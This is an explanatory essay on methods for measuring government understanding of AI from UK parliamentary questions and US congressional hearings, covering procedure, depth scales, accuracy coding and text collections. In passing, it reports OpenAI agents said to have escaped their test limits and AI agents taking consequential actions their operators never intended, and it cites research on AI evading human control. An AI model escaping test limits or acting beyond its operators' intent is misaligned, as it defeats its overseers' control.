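# Using parliamentary and congressional question records to measure government understanding of AI

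## The records: what they contain and how they are produced

Parliamentary questions are questions that legislators ask government ministers, who reply on the public record. Most legislatures also hold committee hearings, in which members question ministers, officials or outside experts and a reporter transcribes the exchange. AI now comes up often in both. Researchers use these records to study how well governments understand AI and its risks, and whether that understanding has improved over the past few years.

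Questions and answers are free to read, and they carry dates and names in a format that changes little over the years. Few other sources make it so easy to compare government statements on one subject. Ministers' briefings are private, and ministers do not sit tests on machine learning. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a page on a site that republishes the UK record, includes a February 2023 question from an MP asking the science department for its assessment of the safety of "human-level machine learning systems". A junior minister, Paul Scully, replied that officials were preparing a white paper on regulation. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a February 2026 question from an MP asking the same department how it defined AI loss of control.

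The words in these records come out of a procedure and are often written by people the records don't name. Anyone using them as evidence needs to know how that procedure works.

### One written question, from draft to answer

A written question is one that a legislator submits in writing to a minister. Parliament publishes it with the minister's answer. On 7 January 2025, for example, a member of the House of Commons submitted question 22249, asking the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology whether he would propose laws to address safety concerns about AI and to ensure its responsible development and deployment. The entry in Parliament's public database, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains the full text of the question and answer, a subject heading, the department, three dates, and markers for withdrawn questions, holding replies and corrected answers.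 It identifies the member and the minister only by number (350 and 4822), so a researcher has to look up their names.

According to *Erskine May*, the standard manual of Westminster procedure, the purpose of such questions is "to obtain information or press for action". Farrah Bhatti, who heads the Commons office that receives questions, cited this phrase to MPs in the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Question 22249 mostly serves the second purpose, since a member who asks whether a minister will legislate usually wants legislation or a refusal in print. A question is therefore poor evidence that the member asking it lacks the information.

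A member may not have typed a question submitted in their name, because MPs can give their staff access to MemberHub, the online system for submitting questions. Bhatti told the committee that clerks trust that the idea came from the member. Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, said in a later session of the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that members stay responsible for whatever their offices submit.

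Next, a clerk in the Table Office (Bhatti's office) checks the draft against the rules. The subject must fall within the minister's responsibilities, the question must have a factual basis, and it should not repeat one that a minister has already answered unless circumstances have changed. The clerk may edit the wording or go back to the member before sending the question to the department. If the question reaches the wrong department, officials transfer it.

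A parliamentary team in the department coordinates the reply. Policy officials do much of the drafting, according to the Civil Service's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021), and may consult analysts, lawyers or the people who run the service in question. They may also use AI tools for some drafts. When an MP asked the science department in February 2025 whether it used AI to answer written questions, the minister Feryal Clark replied that it had no specific policy, that staff had AI tools to support drafting, and that policy officials reviewed every response before ministers signed it off (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025).

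Senior officials oversee draft answers before ministers see them, according to the government's response to the Procedure Committee's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2025). Ministers send some drafts back, and the Foreign Office had set up a monthly feedback session to reduce the number of rewrites. Campbell recalled that as a Home Office minister he saw and signed off every answer before it went out.

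The answer to question 22249 appeared on 15 January. The minister wrote that the government intended to place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, build on voluntary commitments from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and make the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, permanent. Perhaps half a dozen people had contributed to the exchange by then, two of whom are named in the public record.

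### What the dates and standard replies mean

The database gives 9 January as the date for answer to question 22249, and the reply came later. For an ordinary question, the date for answer is the earliest day on which a department may reply, two sitting days after submission, so a reply after that date is not necessarily late. Bhatti described a target of five working days from the date for answer, which puts this reply exactly on time. The Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024), written for civil servants, counts the five days from submission, which makes the same reply a day late. Anyone who uses response time as a sign of how seriously a department takes AI should state which start date they used.

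MPs can also choose the reply date themselves, for up to five questions a day. These are called named day questions, and the department must reply on that date or send a holding reply promising an answer later. On 21 May 2026 one member asked two named day questions about AI. The first asked the science department about security testing of the AI systems that public bodies buy (UK Parliament, 2026). The second asked the Cabinet Office about AI-enabled cyber attacks (UK Parliament, 2026). Both were due on 8 June. The Cabinet Office replied that day and the science department three days later.

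The recorded submission date of a question can be later than the day the MP submitted it if the House was in recess. Under a rule that dates from 2011, questions submitted during a break of less than a week count towards the next sitting day. The House of Commons Commission restated the rule in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) after an MP asked why November recess questions all counted as submitted on the 10th. In longer recesses, clerks hold all questions until a "printing day" shortly before the House returns. An AI incident in late July can therefore appear in the database as a burst of questions dated at the end of August.

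Some published replies contain nothing about the subject. A minister may send a holding reply, refer the member to an earlier answer, or use a standard statement that no answer was possible before the parliamentary session ended. A department may also refuse to answer if the work would cost more than £850, well above the average cost of £219 that the Procedure Committee (2026) reported.

When a department refuses on principle to discuss a topic, most often for national security reasons, clerks stop accepting further questions to that department about it. This "block" can last until the end of the session. A gap in questions about military AI could therefore result from either a block or a lack of interest, and a spreadsheet of questions would not show which.

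Departments also change. In July 2026 the government broke up the science department and spread its functions across other departments (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). A series of AI answers collected under that department's name would stop at that point.

### Oral questions

Ministers also answer questions in person in the Commons chamber. Each department does so once every five sitting weeks, and the Prime Minister every Wednesday. Time in the chamber is limited, so MPs ask fewer oral questions than written ones. In the 2019–21 Parliament, they asked 60 to 80 oral questions per sitting day and more than 300 written ones.

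In an oral exchange, the member submits an opening question in advance, the minister replies, and the member then asks a supplementary question whose wording the minister has not seen. Westminster Brief carries the text of one such exchange from 20 May 2026. In the opening question, the member asked what steps the government was taking to help ensure that AI is developed responsibly. Kanishka Narayan, a junior science minister, listed the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation at the point of use. In the supplementary, the member raised warnings from scientists and Nobel laureates that advanced AI could pose existential risks on the scale of nuclear or biological threats.

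The advance question did not mention the subject the member cared about, so a search of advance questions alone would have missed it. A study of oral questions therefore needs Hansard, the official report of what people said in the chamber. Officials brief ministers on likely supplementary questions, but the replies are still closer to unprepared speech than anything in the written record.

### The United States: hearings, questions for the record and letters

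Congress has no counterpart to either kind of question. Cabinet secretaries are not members and do not answer questions on the House or Senate floor. The nearest equivalents are committee hearings, the written questions that follow them, and letters from members to agencies.

The published record of a hearing combines several kinds of text. On 22 June 2023 the science committee of the House of Representatives held a two-hour hearing on AI with five witnesses. *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024), the transcript, opens with a hearing charter, which is a background paper for members. Opening statements by the chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, come next, followed by 39 pages of the witnesses' oral and written statements. The discussion, in which each member has five minutes to question the panel, comes after these and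 fills 30 pages of a document that runs to well over a hundred.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, used his five minutes to ask whether OpenAI could ever be profitable, how America could lead if its companies gave their models away, and whether federal contractors should have to follow the government's AI risk framework. Answering the last question, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, went further and suggested extending safety conditions to any cloud provider with a federal contract. Summer Lee of Pennsylvania spent much of her time on a statement before asking anything.

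Careless text processing can count some material twice and miss other material. The transcript includes opening statements both as spoken and as prepared, so a keyword count would credit Lofgren with two mentions for her one remark that some people had posited existential risks from AI. Lucas closed the hearing by keeping the record open for ten days for members' written questions. These are called questions for the record, and members send them to witnesses after the hearing for written replies. Replies from four of the five witnesses fill the appendix. The plain-text version omits those pages and the charter because they are images, so a program that reads only that file misses them.

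The five witnesses came from RAND, a venture capital firm, the AI company Hugging Face, Harvard and a Georgetown University research centre, and none represented the government. The transcript is evidence about members of Congress and what outsiders told them, but it contains nothing from the executive branch. To study the executive branch, researchers need hearings at which agency heads testify. Agency heads' replies to questions for the record are the closest American equivalent to a ministerial answer.

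Letters are harder to collect. Members of Congress write to agencies and companies and choose which letters to publish, and there is no single register comparable to the UK database. British committees also send letters, which a study confined to parliamentary questions would miss. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan, by then Minister for AI, about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July, among other things.

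### Why national totals do not compare

Many parliaments limit written questions, but their rules differ widely. The figures below come from evidence by the researcher Ruxandra Serban, cited alongside the UK rules in *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), a submission by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. The last column is a simple calculation. For the UK, it is the online limit multiplied by the 158 days the Commons sat in 2025.

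| Country | Limit for each member | Most one member could submit in a year |
|---|---|---|
| UK (Commons) | 20 per sitting day online; no limit on paper | 3,160 online, more on paper |
| Norway | 2 per week | About 100 |
| France | 52 per session | 52, if a session lasts a year |
| Germany | 4 per month | 48 |
| Canada | 4 awaiting an answer at any one time | Depends on how fast ministers answer |

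A German member who asks about AI uses a quarter of the month's question allowance, while a British member gives up almost nothing. Fifty AI questions from German members may well reflect more considered interest than five hundred from British members, but the totals alone cannot show whether they do. Under Canada's rule, members can ask fewer questions when the government is slow to answer.

The House of Commons limit does not apply in longer recesses, and Nick Beech, a senior clerk, told the Procedure Committee that one member had submitted 340 questions at the end of a single recess. The House of Lords allows only six questions a day and twelve a week, so figures for the two Houses should be treated separately. The Commons made an online limit of five a day permanent in April 2012 and soon raised it to 20. *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* (Self, 2026) reported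 on 23 November that the government now supports a cap on recess questions. The number of questions MPs ask has also risen steeply since 2024, so AI questions should be measured as a share of all questions, even within one country.

### Terms for the rest of the work

A corpus is the full set of texts that a study analyses. It might hold every written question to one department since 2020, or every hearing transcript with "artificial intelligence" in the title. The texts it leaves out limit every finding of the study.

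Attention means how often a subject comes up, regardless of what people say about it. Depth of engagement means how specific, evidence-based and responsive a text is. Question 22249 and the February 2026 question about loss of control each add one to a count of attention, but the second has more depth because it names a particular hazard and asks for a definition that a reader could check. Researchers can observe attention and depth in the text, but they can only infer understanding, meaning accurate knowledge that a person or institution can use in decisions.

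AI risk includes any harm that AI may cause, from fraud and bias today to loss of human control over future systems. Lofgren's opening statement covered both ends of that range in a few sentences. The House of Lords Library describes loss of control as the possibility, raised by some experts, that autonomous systems could evade human oversight. Narayan described research on loss of control in reply to the February 2026 question but never defined it, so researchers cannot take a definition from the government, and each study has to state which harms it counts.

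Precision and recall measure how well a search finds the texts a study wants. Precision is the share of selected texts that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant texts that the search selects. Suppose a record holds 200 questions about AI risk, and a search returns 150 texts, of which 120 are about AI risk. Precision is 120 out of 150, or 80 per cent, and recall is 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent.

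A search that finds more of the relevant questions also tends to return more irrelevant ones. Searching question texts for the phrase "artificial intelligence" finds question 22249 but misses the one about loss of control, whose author wrote "AI". Adding the abbreviation recovers that question, but also returns the February 2025 question, republished by Parallel Parliament, about whether the science department used AI software to answer written questions. That question is about AI but not about its risks.

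## Deciding what to measure: attention, depth and understanding

Political scientists have used question records for decades, mostly to find out what legislators care about. They sort questions by subject, calculate the share of each member's questions on each subject, and look for facts about the member that explain the differences. These studies are the best starting point for using the same records to measure what legislators know about AI, because the researchers had to justify drawing conclusions about legislators from the wording of their questions.

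### What earlier studies inferred from questions

Martin (2010), in *Using Parliamentary Questions to Measure Constituency Orientation*, studied how much Irish legislators work for their own districts at the expense of national policy. A team of seven read 123,762 written questions that members of the Dáil, the lower house, submitted between the 1997 and 2002 elections. Two of the team marked each question separately as local or not, and the team discussed any disagreement. Martin's examples of local questions are about a sports hall for a school in the member's constituency and farm payments to a named person in County Cork.

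Almost 56 per cent of the questions were not local. The median member spent about 42 per cent of their questions on local matters, but three members asked no local questions and two asked only local questions. The local share was about eight percentage points higher among members of the governing parties than among the opposition, and more than 14 points lower among Dublin members than among the rest. A member's education, length of service and vote at the last election made no reliable difference.

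Martin treated members' choice of subject as a sign of their priorities for two reasons. Questions take up time that members or their staff could spend on something else, and party leaders do not control questions the way they control speeches and votes. (The first reason is weaker at Westminster, where an MP can submit 20 questions a day online.) He also argued that members' motives did not matter for his purpose. A member who asks about a school may want information or may want voters to see them asking, but the constituency prompted the question either way.

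A study of knowledge cannot set motive aside like this. An MP might ask what the government is doing about AI-enabled fraud because they don't know, or they might know the answer in detail and ask to embarrass the minister. Martin could count both questions in the same category, but a researcher interested in understanding would need to separate them, and could not do so from the wording alone.

*Parliamentary Questions as Instruments of Substantive Representation* (Saalfeld, 2011) examined whether British MPs from ethnic minorities raise minority concerns more often than other MPs. Saalfeld collected 16,361 written questions from 50 MPs in the 2005–2010 Parliament. Sixteen of the MPs were black, Asian or from another visible minority, nine others were of immigrant origin, and the remaining 25 were a random sample matched to them by party and type of constituency. He searched the questions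 for terms such as "asylum", "deport" and "Muslim", then read the results to remove false matches, which left 1,014.

The minority MPs submitted 30 per cent of all the questions but 53 per cent of those on immigration and minorities, and 71 per cent of the 333 on diversity and equality. MPs of every background asked more about these subjects if they had more non-white constituents. Saalfeld called the findings tentative because they rest on 50 people.

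Saalfeld's study draws partly on the view of some political theorists that representatives must share a group's experiences to understand its needs. Question counts could not test that claim, and Saalfeld drew conclusions only about MPs' agendas and the electoral incentives behind them. *Minority-Ethnic MPs and the Substantive Representation of Minority Interests*, a follow-up that runs to 2011, also draws no conclusions about understanding. It attributes questions on immigration policy to electoral incentives, and the larger number of questions on minority interests from Labour MPs to their political upbringing.

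Studies of the European Parliament link asking questions to a lack of information. Proksch and Slapin (2011), in *Parliamentary Questions and Oversight in the European Union*, argued that national opposition parties use questions there to get information about EU business that governing parties can get through their ministers. They found that members from opposition parties were more likely to ask. Nuria Font and Ixchel Pérez Durán found the same pattern in questions about the EU's regulatory agencies, according to JEPP Online's *The European Parliament oversight of EU agencies through written questions* (2016). On this account, a rise in AI questions would suggest that the members asking them lack information, not that their expertise is growing.

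Michael Kellermann (2016) found that MPs in the House of Commons who were at greater risk of losing their seats referred more often to constituency concerns in their questions. Martin had found no such effect in Ireland, but the two countries have different electoral systems, and the studies used different definitions of local. *Electoral Incentives, Parliamentary Careers and Constituency Focus* (Saalfeld and Schwemmer, 2017) examined the same subject in the Commons between 2001 and 2015. All of this work treats asking a question as a choice made under pressure from voters, parties or career hopes.

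Computer analysis of debates has had similar aims. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates*, reviewed 61 studies, of which 14 tried to detect a speaker's ideology or party and 11 placed speakers or parties on a scale of positions. The review covered only work on opinions and positions, so it does not show whether anyone has tried to measure knowledge. It does show that estimates of position are easier to check, because researchers can compare a member's estimated ideology with the member's recorded party, while no similar record exists of what a member knows about AI.

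### Three measures that come closer to reasoning

Other researchers have tried to score how well people argue or how complex their thinking is. An exchange about AI from 23 December 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2025), is a good test of these measures. John Slinger, the Labour MP for Rugby, cited a University of Oxford press release about how conversational AI can influence political beliefs. He asked the science department what assessment it had made of the impact of AI chatbots on political campaigns, "particularly regarding regulation".

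Narayan replied in five sentences. He wrote that AI was developing quickly and unpredictably and that chatbots "offer both opportunities and risks". He added that the government had to understand their effects scientifically, especially on mental health, and that the AI Security Institute had a range of research projects to inform the government's response. He did not mention campaigns, elections or persuasion.

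Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Jürg Steiner published the Discourse Quality Index, a set of rules for coding political debate, in 2003. They based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that political decisions should rest on reasons that everyone affected could examine. A coder finds each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. The coder scores whether the speaker could talk without interruption, how fully they justified the demand, whether they appealed to a group's interest or the common good, how much respect they showed to others and their arguments, and whether they offered a compromise.

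The justification score is the most useful part here. It is lowest when a speaker gives no reason, higher when she gives a reason without connecting it to her demand, higher still when she makes the connection, and highest when she does so at least twice. A member who says that Britain should license AI developers because AI is dangerous has given an unconnected reason. If she adds that a licence would let a regulator see safety tests before a model's release, she has connected the reason to the demand.

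The index has two weaknesses as a measure of understanding. Coders check whether the connection is present, not whether it is true, so a fluent speaker with a false theory of how AI works can score as high as an expert. The index also needs a demand, and although members write questions to ask for something, they have almost no room to argue for it. Slinger's question contains no explicit demand, so a coder would have nothing to score. The index suits debates and committee sessions better, though its marks for courtesy don't measure knowledge.

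The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock developed integrative complexity, a score from one to seven for the structure of a person's reasoning. A text scores one if the writer sees a subject from a single point of view, three if they recognise more than one, five if they explain how the different considerations affect each other, and seven if they fit those relationships into a wider framework. Even numbers cover cases in between. Tetlock scored interviews with British MPs and found that moderate socialists scored highest, while MPs at both ideological extremes scored lower than moderates.

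Narayan's reply shows why researchers cannot treat this score as a sign of knowledge. A coder could reasonably credit "both opportunities and risks" as recognising two sides of the subject, but the reply contains no information about the matter Slinger raised. Scores also vary with the occasion. Tetlock found that American presidents' speeches became more complex as soon as they took office and did not become more so as they gained experience. He concluded that they had been simplifying for voters as candidates. Ministers who give simple answers may also be simplifying for their audience.

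Textual complexity is the easiest of the three to calculate. The Flesch reading ease score, the classic formula, starts from 206.835 and subtracts 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence and 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. A lower score means a harder text. Arthur Spirling applied measures of this kind to more than half a million Commons speeches from 1832 to 1915. He found that cabinet ministers began to speak more simply after the Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate, bringing in poorer and less educated voters. Spirling attributed the change to ministers' need to appeal to these new voters. Their simpler speeches are not a reason to think they had become less knowledgeable, and the same caution applies to simpler speeches about AI.

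Benoit, Munger and Spirling (2019) built a better measure of how hard political texts are to read. They showed online workers thousands of pairs of short passages, asked which of the two was easier to understand, and used the answers to train a statistical model on features such as sentence length and the rarity of words. The model estimates the probability that a reader will find one text easier than another, but it does not measure how much the writer of either text knows.

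Written questions also distort these scores through their format. A question is usually a single sentence, so each extra word lowers its Flesch score by about one point. Slinger's question has 59 words, of which the first eleven address the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. A peer opens with the five words "To ask His Majesty's Government". Sentence length alone therefore makes the Commons question about six points "harder" than the same question in the Lords. Slinger's reference to the press release takes up another 27 words. Here the higher complexity score reflects some use of evidence, but a long list of place names would have had the same effect.

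None of the three works as a measure of what legislators understand about AI, but the Discourse Quality Index's idea of looking for a stated connection between a problem and a remedy is worth keeping.

### Whose understanding?

"Government understanding" can refer to several groups of people. Questions are evidence about legislators and their offices, ministerial answers are evidence about the executive, and hearing transcripts are evidence about committee members and the witnesses they invite. Hearings can be hard to interpret because members may be performing for voters, and what looks like understanding may be the industry's own way of describing AI.

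*Q&A in Legislative Oversight* (Maricut-Akbik, 2020) scores the strength of questions and the responsiveness of answers separately to study how the European Parliament oversaw the European Central Bank's supervision of banks between 2013 and 2018. A study of AI should also score them separately, because a single score would average a well-informed MP's question with an evasive minister's answer.

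The exchange with Slinger shows how much an answer can differ from what the executive knows. The press release he cited, the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), describes a joint project with the AI Security Institute, which was part of the department that answered him. The study itself, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had been public since July, five months before the exchange, and several of the team, including Hackenburg, worked at the Institute.

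They had run three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade, after its general training, made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The same methods made its factual claims less accurate. The Institute then published a summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, with advice about what policymakers should pay attention to. Part of the British state therefore knew more about the subject of Slinger's question than almost any other organisation in the world, but a researcher who had only the published answer would not guess this.

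A published answer can show only the minimum that the executive knows, and that minimum varies for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. Three of Narayan's replies, written within twelve weeks of each other, illustrate this. In October 2025 an MP asked about compulsory testing of advanced AI before release, and he replied that the Institute had tested more than 30 models (UK Parliament). In December he answered Slinger in generalities. In January 2026 an MP asked which companies besides Google DeepMind had given the Institute early access to their latest models, and he began by declining to give "a running commentary" (UK Parliament), though he presumably knew the answer.

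Comparing different kinds of document can make a government seem to have learned more than it has. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to the Commons on 7 September, Narayan (2026) gave a far more detailed account of AI than in his December answer to Slinger. He told MPs that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also described incidents in which AI agents, left alone for hours or days, had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. Some of the added detail may reflect what the government learned over the summer. But ministers choose the time and subject of a written statement, whereas an MP chooses the subject of a question. A study should therefore compare documents of the same kind.

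Committee texts are similarly hard to attribute. In the September letter about OpenAI's agents, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British AI regulation, including no legal powers to access models and no duty to report incidents. Both documents show detailed engagement. But the report was published in the name of eleven MPs after they had heard witnesses, and it would be a mistake to credit each of them with everything in it.

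### An illustrative scale of depth

The illustrative scale below sorts texts into five levels by depth of engagement. Researchers would need to test and adjust it before having people or language models code thousands of texts with it. The examples come from *Taylor Tabled 2025-2026* (2026), Lord Taylor of Warwick's list of the questions he has put to the government. He is a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party group.

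| Level | What the text contains | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in passing | Whether the competition regulator has adequate powers over digital markets, "including markets involving artificial intelligence technologies" (3 June) |
| 2 | AI as the topic, with no particular use or harm | What the government is doing to support AI start-ups (20 May) |
| 3 | A named use or harm | The use of AI to support air traffic control (1 July) |
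| 4 | A stated mechanism or cited evidence | What it means for national cyber security that malicious actors use AI to find and exploit software vulnerabilities (4 June) |
| 5 | A test of whether a policy meets that mechanism | Whether existing rules adequately allocate responsibility for harm from AI tools in NHS clinical decisions (10 June) |

Lord Taylor submitted all five questions within six weeks, so the scale can only describe questions, not the members who submit them.

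Slinger's question belongs at level 4 because he cited evidence about a specific effect of AI. It falls short of level 5 because he mentioned regulation without naming a rule whose adequacy the minister could confirm or deny. In a closely related question at around the same time, Lord Taylor asked what assessment the government had made of the scale and impact of AI-generated political misinformation, and what it was doing to protect democratic processes (Parallel Parliament's *Lord Taylor of Warwick Alert Sample* (2026) gives the date of the answer as 2 January). He named a harm but cited no evidence, which puts his question at level 3. The two levels differ only because Slinger cited a press release, and readers of a study should know that such a small difference can change a question's level.

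Lord Taylor's July questions also test the scale, because their wording is so uniform. He submitted 24 questions to nine departments between 1 and 13 July, and 22 of them contain the words "what assessment they have made". Slinger used almost the same phrase. Such repetition is normal in parliamentary questions and is not in itself a sign of shallow engagement. Cambridge Assessment's *Summarising parliamentary questions* (2019) analysed 962 questions to the education department and found that the most common word pairs were "department-make", "last-year" and "department-take". Coders should ignore the stock phrase and look at what follows it.

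The questions that follow it in July vary a good deal. Lord Taylor's question about whether the government can deliver its AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres, by 2030 is about AI policy but no particular use or harm, so it scores 2. Most of the others score 3, including one on the risks that AI agents in financial markets pose to financial stability. His question of 13 July refers to a legal statement on liability for AI harms, so it arguably scores 4.

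On 7 July, a member asked whether the rules for AI models that give consumers personalised financial guidance were adequate. This resembles a level 5 question because it is about whether a policy is good enough. It is a level 3 question, however, because he did not say what might go wrong, so there is nothing to test the policy against.

By the same reasoning, some coders would mark down the NHS question in the table because Lord Taylor did not explain why AI should make it harder to decide who is responsible for a mistake. I would keep it at 5 because he identified a specific way the law could fail, and the answer confirmed that the risk was real. According to UK Parliament's *NHS* (2026), the health department replied that existing law provided a strong basis, but conceded that AI raised new issues about dividing responsibility between manufacturers, software licensors and users. The department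 had commissioned NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, to examine these issues.

A clearer case of level 5 is a March 2026 question to the science department, in the UK Parliament's record. The member asked how the AI Security Institute would receive systematic information about incidents with autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure, to help it research AI's ability to evade human control. The member had identified something the Institute would need to do its job and asked whether it existed.

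Some questions fit the scale badly. In April 2026 a peer asked whether ministers had met their duty under section 135 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 by publishing an impact assessment on AI and copyright that chose no preferred option (UK Parliament). The question scrutinises a policy precisely, but it concerns compliance with a statute and not how AI causes harm. Researchers studying AI risk could reasonably score it 3, while those studying legislative oversight might want a separate category. Researchers should write down their rule before coding begins.

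The levels also give only a ranking. The distance from level 1 to 2 need not equal the distance from 4 to 5, so an average depth of 3.4 has no clear meaning. Reporting the share of texts at each level is better.

### A separate code for accuracy

Depth and accuracy need separate codes, because a question can be detailed and wrong. If an MP had cited the Oxford study as proof that AI sways voters by tailoring its arguments to each individual, the question would have reached level 4 for both its evidence and its mechanism, but it would have been mistaken. AISI reported that tailoring had an effect of less than one percentage point, and that the number of checkable facts in the model's arguments mattered far more. AISI also warned against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones, so a question that cited the study for that claim would also be inaccurate.

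Four values are enough for a first attempt: accurate, inaccurate, disputed by experts at the time, and no checkable claim. Most questions will fall into the last group. The question about air traffic control, for instance, contains no claim that could be false, and neither does the NHS question, unless one counts its assumption that AI tools can cause harm. Slinger's question does contain a checkable claim, and it is accurate, since the title and date he gave match the university's press release. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) had announced the same findings on 4 December under another headline, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, and a coder who found only that version would wrongly record an error.

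Coders should judge each claim by what experts knew on the day the member submitted it. In December 2025 an MP could fairly have written that AI had yet to out-argue professional debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* overturned that the following June, in experiments that pitted AI against elite debaters, including four world champions. Marking the December claim as inaccurate would penalise the MP for failing to predict a result. It would also distort trends, because older questions would look less accurate the longer a researcher waited to code them. A study can avoid this by keeping a dated file of the main findings on each topic and giving coders only those that were public when the question was submitted.

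### The person asking may know everything or nothing

The strongest objection to using questions as a measure of understanding is that the person asking may already know the answer, or may understand nothing about the subject. There is good evidence for both possibilities. Government backbenchers sometimes ask questions that invite ministers to advertise their successes, as Saalfeld pointed out. Slinger belongs to the governing party, and his question could have been meant to help the department, to press it, or to learn something. A member who understands nothing about the subject may ask a question written by staff, or one worded by a charity, a company or a language model. The answers have the same weakness, since officials may research or draft them with AI tools. In February 2026 ministers told the Lords that the government collects no data on how many answers are produced this way (UK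 Parliament).

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of all MPs' offices understand a topic, and that six in ten of those would produce a level 5 question about it, compared with one in ten of the others. Then 86 per cent of level 5 questions come from offices that understand the topic (30 out of every 35). Now suppose that a campaign group emails a well-written question to every MP and half of the uninformed offices submit it. The proportion falls to 55 per cent (30 out of 55), barely above the 50 per cent of all offices that understand the topic. The questions are as deep as before, but they are much weaker evidence that the offices submitting them understand the topic.

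Because of this objection, written questions cannot support claims about how well named individuals understand AI. A study should not rank MPs by their questions, or conclude that a member who asks simple questions, or none, is ignorant. Nor should it treat an average rise in depth as proof that members have learned something, since better briefings would have the same effect. Unscripted exchanges are somewhat better evidence about individuals, because a member who has to react to an unexpected answer cannot rely entirely on a prepared text.

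Researchers can still use question records to identify which subjects members chose to raise, as Martin did, provided that questions are limited enough that raising one subject means leaving out another. They can also describe how specific the demands on ministers were, and whether that changed. If level 4 and 5 questions become a larger share of the total across many members and both Houses, then Parliament as an institution, including its staff and the outside groups that feed it ideas, has become better at scrutinising AI. That would matter even if most members knew no more than before. A detailed and accurate answer also shows that somebody in a department had the information, whoever wrote the answer.

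Question records also support claims about what people said or wrote. A study could state that by 23 December 2025 an MP, Slinger, had drawn the science department's attention, in writing, to the Oxford persuasion study, and that the reply from the minister, Narayan, did not discuss it. It could not state that Slinger had read the Oxford paper, or that Narayan had not.

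## Assembling the texts and finding those about AI

After choosing a measure, a researcher has to decide which chambers to cover and over what period. A study of AI should start well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that later years can be compared with earlier ones. Few ready-made collections of parliamentary text include material from both before and after that date.

ParlaMint, a free collection of about eight million speeches from 29 European countries and regions, records each speaker's party and role. Erjavec, Kopp and colleagues released version 5.0 in July 2025, but most of its series run only from 2015 to mid-2022. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, covers speeches from January 2023 onward. Combining the two would leave out the second half of 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

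A collection's speeches can end years before its release date. The *ParlEE plenary speeches V4 data set* (2025) came out in July 2025, but its speeches end in 2019. *Automatically Updated Corpora of EU National Parliaments with Terminology Extraction* (Blahuš and Mikušek, 2025) reports that ParlSpeech, which covers nine countries for 21 to 32 years each, has had no new data since 2020. Blahuš and Mikušek's own collection, ParlaTalk, is updated every 20 days, but its Irish, Hungarian and Slovak texts begin only in 2022. Researchers who need only one country may do better with a national collection such as the *Danish Legislative Speech Corpus* (Hjorth, 2024), which runs from 1997 to 2024.

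These collections consist mainly of debates, so researchers who want written questions usually have to go to the parliaments themselves. UK Parliament's *Written questions, answers and statements* covers both Houses but refers readers to Hansard for older texts. The Commons switched from Hansard to this service on 12 September 2014, so a Commons series that starts in 2010 must combine the two sources. The Houses of the Oireachtas (2017), Ireland's national parliament, offer questions as well as debates back to 1919. *Database of Parliamentary Speeches in Ireland, 1919–2013* (Herzog and Mikhaylov, 2018) links 4.4 million debate contributions and written answers to their speakers, but its data end in March 2013. For the United States, GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings* offers a selection of hearings from 1995 onwards, though transcripts can appear up to two years late and some committees publish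 none there.

| Source | Texts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | Written questions and answers, both Houses | 2014 to now |
| Houses of the Oireachtas | Irish debates and questions | Debates from 1919 to now |
| GovInfo | Selected US committee hearings | 1995 to now |
| ParlaMint (Erjavec and colleagues) | Debates, 29 European countries and regions | Mostly 2015 to mid-2022 |
| ParlSpeech | Debates, nine countries | 21 to 32 years each; no new data since 2020 |
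| ParlaTalk (Blahuš and Mikušek) | Debates, 22 EU states | First year varies from 1937 to 2022; still growing |
| Chueri and Törnberg | Lower-house debates, 33 countries | January 2023 to April 2026 |

### From download to data

The easiest way to download records is through an API, a service that lets a program request them directly. UK Parliament's *API directory* lists separate APIs for written questions, oral questions, members and committees. The questions data identifies people by number, and the members API supplies their names. A version of an API may gain fields but never lose them, so a study is easier to repeat if it states the version used. But departments do correct answers after publication, so researchers should keep a dated copy of what they downloaded.

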